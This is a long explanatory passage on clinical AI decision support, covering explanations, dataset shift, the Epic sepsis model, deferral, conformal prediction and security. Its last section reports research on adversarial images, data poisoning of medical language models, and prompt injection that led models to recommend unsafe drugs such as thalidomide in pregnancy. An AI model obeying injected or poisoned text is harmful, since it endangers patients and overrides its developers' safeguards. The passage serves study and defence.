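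GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so explanations can prevent fewer errors and users get less practice at finding them.

### Why explanations make wrong advice persuasive

Most explanations give reasons only for the answer the model chose. A wrong answer usually has some evidence in its favour, or the model would not have produced it. If a model mistakes a harmless mole with an uneven edge for melanoma, a heat map that highlights the edge gives the physician a real reason to agree. She may not think of the reasons against the diagnosis. Evaluative AI would show her the evidence on both sides.

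People may also take any explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced levels of trust similar to real explanations. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

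People can easily mistake extra detail about an AI's advice for proof that the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI that judged each car from both its photographs and its technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Participants who saw that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, but seeing that they disagreed made no difference. Agreement did not make the advice more reliable, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not.

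Some participants in the same experiment also read plain-language explanations, which did improve their accuracy. These participants followed correct advice more often but were no better at overriding wrong advice.

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, and an explanation persuades people to accept an additional 8% of its right advice and 8% of its wrong advice. They gain six correct decisions and lose two, assuming they would have decided wrongly after rejecting right advice and correctly after rejecting wrong advice. If the AI is right in only 25 cases, the same explanation gains them two correct decisions and loses six. A hospital that tested the explanation only with an accurate model would not discover this net loss.

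### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations seem to help more when users can check them against something they can see or already know, such as the kidney tests in the earlier example of a reduced dose.

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* tested a very short explanation of this kind. The 105 participants ran a restaurant kitchen in a computer game and had to deliver several meals on time. In most versions, a planning program recommended the next step. In one version, the recommendation was "Chop the tomato." Another version listed every meal that might need a chopped tomato, and a third named the one meal the step was for, such as the salad. In some groups, about 15% of the recommendations were deliberately bad.

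Players who knew which meal a step was for avoided more bad recommendations, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the two games. They could look at the delivery times and see that the salad was not urgent. The list of possible meals was longer but gave players nothing definite to check, and it did not help. Players who had seen the single meal also tended to do better in a later game without advice, which suggests that they had learned how to plan.

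The test suited the explanation unusually well. The researchers had created each bad recommendation by swapping in a step for a later meal, so naming the meal exposed the mistake. A physician's system can go wrong in many more ways, and a single phrase is unlikely to expose them all. Each group also had only 15 players.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reaches a similar conclusion using mazes. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, so they are more likely to check if the explanation saves them a lot of work. A line drawn through a difficult maze does this, because following the line is much easier than solving the maze.

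A heat map might do the same for a radiologist who knows what a lesion looks like. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They got better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. Heat maps made little difference in the study of neurosurgeons, so the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps. What the user can verify probably depends on the disease, the quality of the map and the user's training.

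### Is explanation a false hope?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a physician about an individual patient. A heat map doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area influenced the model, so she has to guess, and she will tend to choose the feature she would have looked for herself. The researchers recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation instead, just as physicians already prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole.

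Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. A physician who can do this understands something about the system, even if she could never follow its calculations. Hatherley and colleagues also want hospitals to combine these explanations with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail.

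This defence refutes the claim that post hoc explanations are worthless because they are approximations. It doesn't show that they usually improve decisions, and Hatherley and colleagues agree that researchers still need to find out when they do. The experiment by Senoner and colleagues shows that explanations can help, but in several other experiments they added little or no benefit beyond the AI's answer. A hospital that wants to justify an explanation by its effect on accuracy should therefore test it with its own staff, including on cases where the model is wrong.

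Validation can miss dangerous errors, as the pneumonia model shows. The model would have appeared accurate when tested on other patients from the same hospitals, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care and survived. Running it silently alongside normal care would have given the same false reassurance. The danger would have appeared only when physicians began to follow the model and sent patients with asthma home. Reading the model revealed the problem before anyone was hurt.

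A SHAP chart could have revealed it too, since asthma would have appeared as a feature that lowers the risk. But this only works if the feature is recorded and has a recognisable name. Hatherley and colleagues cite a later study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that post hoc explanations may fail to expose a false pattern in the data. If a model identifies the sicker patients by a faint mark from a particular scanner, a heat map may not make that obvious to someone who isn't looking for it.

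A way to check the facts may matter more to a decision-maker than an explanation of the model. Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases on their own. On recorded calls, the system recognised more cases and did so faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers did not recognise significantly more cases with the system than without it, because they rarely acted properly on its alerts.

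The system did not show which words had triggered an alert or how confident it was, and Amann and colleagues think this may have contributed to the dispatchers' distrust. Its many false alarms may have contributed too, since fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest. An explanation would have to be very short, because the patient's chances of survival fall with every minute without chest compressions. Highlighting the caller's words "he's making a strange snoring noise" might be enough to make a dispatcher take the alert seriously. But she can also ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, as the protocol already requires after an alert, and learn about the patient's condition without knowing why the system raised the alert.

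## Why do systems fail on cases they were not built for, and can they adapt?

The pneumonia model predicted deaths well as long as hospitals kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care. Other systems also fail when conditions change, and they can be rigid in three ways. Some have a fixed scope and are useless or misleading outside it. Some have a fixed model, so advice that was once sound goes out of date. Others don't let users add what they know, even when a user can see that the advice ignores something important.

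MYCIN was rigid in three ways. It couldn't handle viral infections at first, its drug statistics became outdated, and physicians couldn't volunteer crucial facts. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, retraining a hospital's model every month can keep it current, but doesn't enable it to accept information that a nurse volunteers.

### Rules that run out

A rule-based system is brittle because experts can only write rules for situations they foresee. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, so experts write rules that use a few findings and ignore the rest. These rules fail when one of the ignored findings matters.

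Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, described a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty old car. The program applies its rule about spots as written, but it has no information that cars don't catch diseases, so it can't detect that the case is outside its scope. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that such programs lack, and its developers were still adding knowledge decades later.

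The obvious remedy is to add rules, but the experts who supply them often can't explain how they decide, and someone has to keep the rules current. For example, the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure computers for its customers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON worked well enough to be worth the effort, but it was becoming harder to change because any new rule could interact with thousands of old ones.

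### A computer that treated the forecast as fact

Designers usually protect against brittleness by leaving the final decision to a person. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that seeing the system's suggestion early can affect how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) describe the pilots' results in detail in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

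The pilots had to reroute an aircraft in flight that was heading for bad weather. Ten of them sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had all of these tools, but the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as the case began.

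In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's default suggestion passed between two severe thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the chance that the storms might merge. Pilots know that summer storms in Texas are volatile. Even so, four of the ten who were shown the suggestion without asking for it chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who only sketched routes.

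These numbers are small. Even if the designs made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between one and four would appear about 30% of the time. The pilots' behaviour is more informative. Nine of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion worked out at least one very different route, so they were not accepting it blindly. Several considered flying west of the storms but rejected that route solely because of moderate turbulence near its end. They then went back to the computer's suggestion, whose weaknesses they had not examined as closely. One later said he would prefer the western route.

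A case in which the computer's suggestion was reasonable gives stronger evidence of its influence. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew close to a storm, as it suggested. Only two of the ten who sketched their routes did so, and six left more room. To sketch a route, they had to zoom in on the point where it passed the storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. The other 20 pilots mostly checked the finished route on a national map, where it looked fine.

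Removing the suggestions would have caused different mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm system that used 24% more fuel than the sensible route.

The pilots could tell the computer how much turbulence to accept, but not that the storm might move farther than forecast. An option to keep a wider distance from storms would have let them account for this before the computer searched for a route.

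Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same effect in military planning. Their program, Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. Users can switch some of its assumptions on or off, such as whether the enemy would leave a defending unit alone on a route. Eighteen members of the American armed forces planned for three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel left out every plan where the enemy defended all the approaches.

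Users' plans for that scenario were no worse on average with Weasel than without it, although some users repeated the omission. The paper reports three such users in one passage and five in another, while one person made the same mistake without Weasel. An incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route, because a user can add to it.

Smith and colleagues found that people copied the computer's bad plans less often if they explored the problem first. Planning first didn't seem to help with Weasel. Four of the five users who copied its mistake had already made their own plans, but two of the experiment's three procedures asked for the user's own plan first, so we would expect three or four of the five to have planned first even if the order had no effect.

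### When the patients change

A learned model produces an output for any input in the right format, so it can't run out of rules as a rule-based system can. Its difficulty is dataset shift, a difference between the data its developers used and the data it receives in use. Even a simple shift can have a large effect. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

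| | 10% of patients have the disease | 2% of patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The model tells sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both hospitals. But a physician who believed about half of its alarms in the first hospital will find that most are false when she moves to the second.

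Sensitivity and specificity can also change. Suppose a hospital measures lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis, only when a physician is worried about a patient. A model can learn to treat the presence of the test as a sign of danger. If the hospital then starts testing everyone who arrives, scores go up even though patients are no sicker. In other cases, the disease itself changes, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug.

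### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, much worse than the results Epic had reported. This means the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

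*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two Texas emergency departments, cites earlier research on admitted patients that found the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would miss 47 cases and raise more than 150 false alarms.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it used billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered imprecise.

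Dataset shift was therefore only part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also mention that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A physician who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can look accurate without giving her any new information. The model's performance also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

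Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it this way. They set the alarm threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
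|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 86 to 93% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. For the new version, that share was still 74 to 87%, depending on the site, and it missed 40% of cases by design. A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Michigan, for example, would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

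The results also leave out some difficult patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. When the model correctly flagged sepsis, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it. That could be long enough to help, but the study didn't test whether patients did better.

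Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they compared the same predictions with three official definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, so the model's measured performance could rise or fall when a hospital changes its definition. For predictions about the next eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.90 in the emergency department but only 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers trained the model on patients from early 2023 and found no decline during their test, from March to August 2024, but five and a half months is too short to rule out a slower decline.

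### Do language models remove the fixed scope?

A language model can respond to almost any case a user can describe. The one at Penda Health could respond to any visit without anyone writing rules for each disease, unlike the rule-based reminders that came before it. The user can also add a fact in an ordinary sentence, which neither MYCIN nor the flight planner allowed.

There is some evidence that this breadth extends to untidy cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, later extended), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of fewer than 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. It named the right diagnosis more often than two experienced physicians who read the same records. Its advantage was largest when patients had just arrived and their records contained the least information. But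 staff had already asked the questions and written down the answers, and nobody treated a patient on the model's advice.

Language models can fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen the new option. All six models scored lower than on the original questions, by between about 9 percentage points (DeepSeek-R1) and about 38 (Llama 3.3). The altered questions may also be harder for people, since they have to rule out every other option, but the study did not test any people.

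*Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example. In a well-known dilemma, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents agreed to the transfusion, many models still discussed how to override a refusal. The models seem to have answered the common version of the story instead of the one they were given. A physician with an unusual patient could similarly get advice meant for a typical one.

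These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may avoid such mistakes. The later Penda trial, which used real patients, suggests that a system can give sensible advice in nearly every case without making a measurable difference to patients. Reviewers thought most of the red alerts were appropriate, but the trial did not show that fewer treatments failed.

A language model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. Developers can connect it to a search of current guidelines, which is much cheaper than retraining it, but then someone has to keep the document collection up to date. Users can also add facts themselves, but they may add mistakes that the model then repeats, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

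Brittleness may be harder to notice in language models than it was in MYCIN. When MYCIN had no rule for an infection, a physician might see that its questions made no sense, but a language model is likely to answer fluently whether or not it has learned anything relevant.

### Monitoring, recalibration and retraining

To detect dataset shift, a hospital has to keep monitoring its model. It can compare the model's predictions with patient outcomes, but this is slow when the disease is rare. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and the hospital has 20 cases a month, it should catch about 16, but in roughly one month in eleven it will catch 13 or fewer by chance. A fall in sensitivity to 65% would also produce about 13, so one poor month is weak evidence that the model has gotten worse. The hospital can check other signs within days, such as how many alerts the model raises or how many laboratory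 values are missing.

If only the frequency of the disease has changed, recalibration may be enough. This adjusts the model's stated probabilities and leaves the rest of it alone. It is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the old population).

In the hospital where 10% of patients are sick, the odds that an alarm is correct are 80/90, or 0.89. For the hospital where 2% are sick, we multiply those odds by (2/98) / (10/90), which is about 0.18. The new odds are 0.16, or a probability of 14%, as in the table. This hospital can raise its threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will miss more cases.

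The formula assumes that sick patients look the same in both places and that healthy patients do too. If the meaning of a test has changed, as in the lactate example, developers have to retrain the model on recent cases. They need enough cases with reliable outcomes, which a small hospital may not have. Retraining on new data also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt what the model learns.

When staff prevent harm by acting on a model's alerts, the data used to monitor the model can become misleading. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would get worse without treatment, and staff respond to the alerts and prevent this in 20 of them. In the records, only 20 of the 100 got worse, so the model will look half as precise as it was. If developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it may learn that such patients are fairly safe. This is the same mistake as in the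 asthma example, but here the model helped cause it. Withholding alerts for a random sample of patients is one way to avoid the problem, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

### Combining rules with learned models

Rules and learned models tend to fail in different ways, so some developers use both. In *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making*, Kovalchuk, Kopanitsa and colleagues (2020) propose combining them in three stages. Rules from official guidelines first establish the kind of case and which data matter. A learned model then makes a prediction within those limits, and a final stage explains the prediction and relates it to medical knowledge. The researchers applied this to predicting type 2 diabetes, building on a questionnaire that physicians already knew.

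They also describe a system by Caballero-Ruiz and colleagues that helps manage patients' blood sugar. A learned model matches each reading to a meal, and rules then recommend treatment changes. In a randomised trial, the system reduced the time clinicians spent face to face with patients by 89%. This division makes sense because matching readings to meals requires pattern recognition, and physicians can read and correct the treatment rules.

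A hybrid system can also enforce a limit that the data don't contain. A rule requiring a physician's review before any patient with both pneumonia and asthma goes home would have blocked the pneumonia model's most dangerous advice. But someone would have had to know about the danger to write the rule, and the hospital would have to keep both the rules and the model current.

Systems can also learn from users' objections. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that suggests routes to airline dispatchers. If a dispatcher rejects a route, the program asks for the reason, such as the weather, and uses the answer to improve later suggestions. The pilots in the 1994 experiment lacked something close to this. The feedback helps with future flights more than with the current one, and the program could also learn dispatchers' bad habits, such as their tendency to prefer familiar routes.

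### Passing cases to a person

A system can also decline to advise on cases it is likely to get wrong, which researchers call abstention, or deferral if a person then takes over. A simple version defers whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. A better one also considers the person, and defers when

P(person is right about this case) > P(model is right about this case).

If a model's confidence in its diagnosis of a lesion is 70% and dermatologists are right about 80% of similar lesions, the dermatologist should decide. If dermatologists are right about only 60%, deferring to them would make the outcome worse, despite the model's uncertainty.

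Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a system of this kind, called CoDoC, on past mammograms from British breast screening. According to *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, it would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Clinicians had read these images during normal screening, and they might read differently if they saw only the cases a machine passed to them.

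Deferral works only if the model's confidence falls on cases it was not trained to handle. Suppose a model can choose among seven skin diseases and is shown an eighth. Its probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so it may assign 95% to one of the seven and fail to defer. Developers can add a separate check on whether a case resembles the training data, but an image can resemble that data and still show a disease that was not in it.

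### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of possible answers. The set might contain one diagnosis when uncertainty is low and several when it is high. The method works with any model and guarantees that the set will include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that developers did not use for training. For each case, it calculates

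score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.

A high score means the model did badly. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. In general, for n cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 80% to basal cell carcinoma, 12% to melanoma and 8% to actinic keratosis, the set contains only basal cell carcinoma. If it gives them 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains all three.

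The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, because her score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct diagnosis. Tied scores can make the chance slightly higher.

Dataset shift invalidates this argument, because a patient from a different population is no longer equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. If the model assigns the right diagnosis a probability below 15% for 30% of patients at a new hospital, the sets will include the right diagnosis for only 70%. The hospital will discover this only by comparing the sets with confirmed diagnoses. The sets also can never include a diagnosis that is missing from the model's list.

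The guarantee also holds only on average. Among 100 patients, the sets might include the correct diagnosis for 85 of 90 with common diseases but only 5 of 10 with rare ones. The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each disease, but it needs enough past cases of each.

Experiments suggest that people can use such sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which some people saw conformal sets and others saw sets of a fixed size. Both kinds included the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with conformal sets. They may have used the varying size to judge when to be careful.

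Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that for easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because users most need help with unfamiliar cases, but the study used everyday pictures, not medical images.

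*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,751 people in which some had to choose from the system's set of suggested answers, while others could also choose an answer outside it. Those restricted to the set did better. The others apparently chose outside the set more often when it contained the right answer than when it didn't. A hospital would find it hard to impose this limit on a physician who is responsible for the decision, and after a dataset shift the limit would force her to be wrong whenever the set lacked the right diagnosis.

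### What an update costs

Evidence for the old version of a model doesn't automatically apply to a retrained one. The hospital has to test the new version, including on groups of patients for whom the old one worked well. It could run both versions side by side for a while and show staff only the old one's advice. This delays the benefit of the new version. Regulators may also want to review the change, unless they have approved a plan for it in advance.

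After an update, users also have to relearn when to doubt the system. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 children, and all 20 are infants. A paediatrician who has learned this checks every infant carefully and corrects 16 of the errors, so together they get 96 cases right. An update then reduces the model's errors to 10, all in older children. If she keeps checking only the infants, they get 90 right together, fewer than before the update, even though the model alone has improved from 80 to 90.

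Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. People in their experiment learned when a model tended to fail, and a more accurate update could still worsen the decisions they made with it if it introduced errors in new places. The researchers suggest measuring compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the paediatrician's case, the new version is wrong on 10 of the 80 children the old one got right, so compatibility is 70/80, or 88%.

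Developers can train a model to avoid new errors of this kind, but this usually makes the model less accurate. They can also tell users which cases have changed when the errors fall into an obvious group, such as older children. Warning users is much harder when a supplier updates a language model that thousands of hospitals use for different purposes, because the supplier and the hospitals may not know where the new errors are.

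## How can a system be attacked, and what defends it?

The sepsis model and the flight planner failed without being attacked. An attacker looks for cases a system gets wrong and supplies them on purpose, so a model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it withstands attack. If a model is wrong in one ordinary case in a thousand, an attacker who knows how to produce that case can make it wrong every time.

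### Who would gain from a wrong answer?

In American health care, the most likely attackers may be people who already use the system. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point to insurance billing in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. A hospital describes each visit with billing codes, and the insurer decides whether to pay, increasingly with the help of machine learning. The hospital wants a larger payment than the insurer wants to make, and some physicians and hospitals already upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided.

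Other adjustments are harder to call fraud. Finlayson and colleagues found that the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised physicians on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the physician has still chosen the input to change the output. Software could search for such combinations automatically.

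Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if an image classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma, which the insurer could catch by checking that the skin in the photograph belongs to the patient. The dermatologist might then alter the patient's own photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Even turning the camera might work, since rotating an image to a particular angle can fool some classifiers.

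Insurers, drug companies and physicians also have reasons to mislead an algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever an algorithm confirms the disease, and alters mildly positive images to avoid paying. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial. A physician might mislead an algorithm to help a patient, for example by choosing words that stop it from refusing an opioid she is sure the patient needs.

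In several of these examples, the algorithm's output is effectively the decision. If the algorithm only advises an employee of the insurer, the employee must also accept the manipulated advice for the attack to succeed.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A simple model shows how a tiny alteration can do this. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Each change moves the score by only 0.001, but they all push in the same direction, so the total is

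1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic formula, moving the score from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the stated risk of cancer from 38% to 62%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. A model can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attacker. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the attacker could move the score by only 0.01. This helps explain why images, which have many thousands of inputs, are so vulnerable.

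A neural network often behaves almost like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. An attacker can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions another early explanation, that developers never have enough data to cover every combination of so many inputs.

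Finlayson and Kohane's team used public images and methods similar to those of leading medical systems to build three classifiers, one each to detect diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma. The researchers then altered the test images imperceptibly. In one version of the attack, they used the classifier itself to calculate the changes. In the other, they calculated the changes on a separately trained model of the same design, then tried the altered images on the original classifier.

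| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. An attacker can often guess the design, because most successful published models for medical images adapt one of a few standard networks.

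The classifiers' average confidence in their answers to the altered images was also 91–100%. A system that passes only its low-confidence cases to a physician would have left most of these images unreviewed.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch that works on any image. An attacker could attach it to a camera lens without touching the hospital's files. The patch reduced accuracy to below 10% even when the attacker had only a similar model, but a radiologist who looked at the image would probably notice it.

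These experiments show that accurate classifiers can be very fragile, but the researchers could feed altered images directly into their own models. A real attacker would need access to the image files or the camera. Some people with a motive, such as the dermatologist, have that access.

### False information in the training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone who labels enough melanomas as harmless moles can cause a model to miss them. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on text from the web, where anyone can publish.

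In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how little false text an attacker would need to compromise a medical language model. They simulated an attack by implanting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the American health agency AHRQ. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data was enough to make harmful answers significantly more likely. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful responses.

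The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning. A benchmark may contain few questions on the topic an attacker has targeted, and a poisoned model can answer the rest correctly.

The increase was modest, and in a real attack the false pages would first have to get past the developer's filters. NYU Langone describes how an attacker might hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a program gathering training text could collect it. The researchers' example was an invented study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

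If a system searches a collection of documents before it answers, an attacker may be able to influence its next answer with one false guideline in the collection, without affecting the system's training. A hospital can fix this by deleting the document, whereas removing a falsehood that a model has learned usually requires further training.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes a direct form, in which the user types a malicious instruction, such as one to override the system's safeguards and list every patient with HIV. In the indirect form, a third party plants the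 instruction in something the model will process, such as a referral letter, and the physician may never see it.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. It ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with injected instructions and three times without. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation and promoted a remedy such as red ginseng. Others cited invented guidelines or research in favour of a dangerous drug.

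The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94%) and in 4 of 108 ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in all of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. The recommendation was still present two messages later in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

The researchers then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the scenario in which a pregnant woman asks about nausea. The injected text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None recommended it without the injection. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, and newer models may resist the attack better.

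The setting was only partly realistic. The researchers' software inserted the instructions into the patient's messages, so a real attacker would first have to control the patient's browser or another program between the patient and the model. No clinician read the advice. Almost any physician would refuse to give thalidomide to a pregnant woman but might not notice a smaller error, such as a dose slightly too high for the patient's kidneys.

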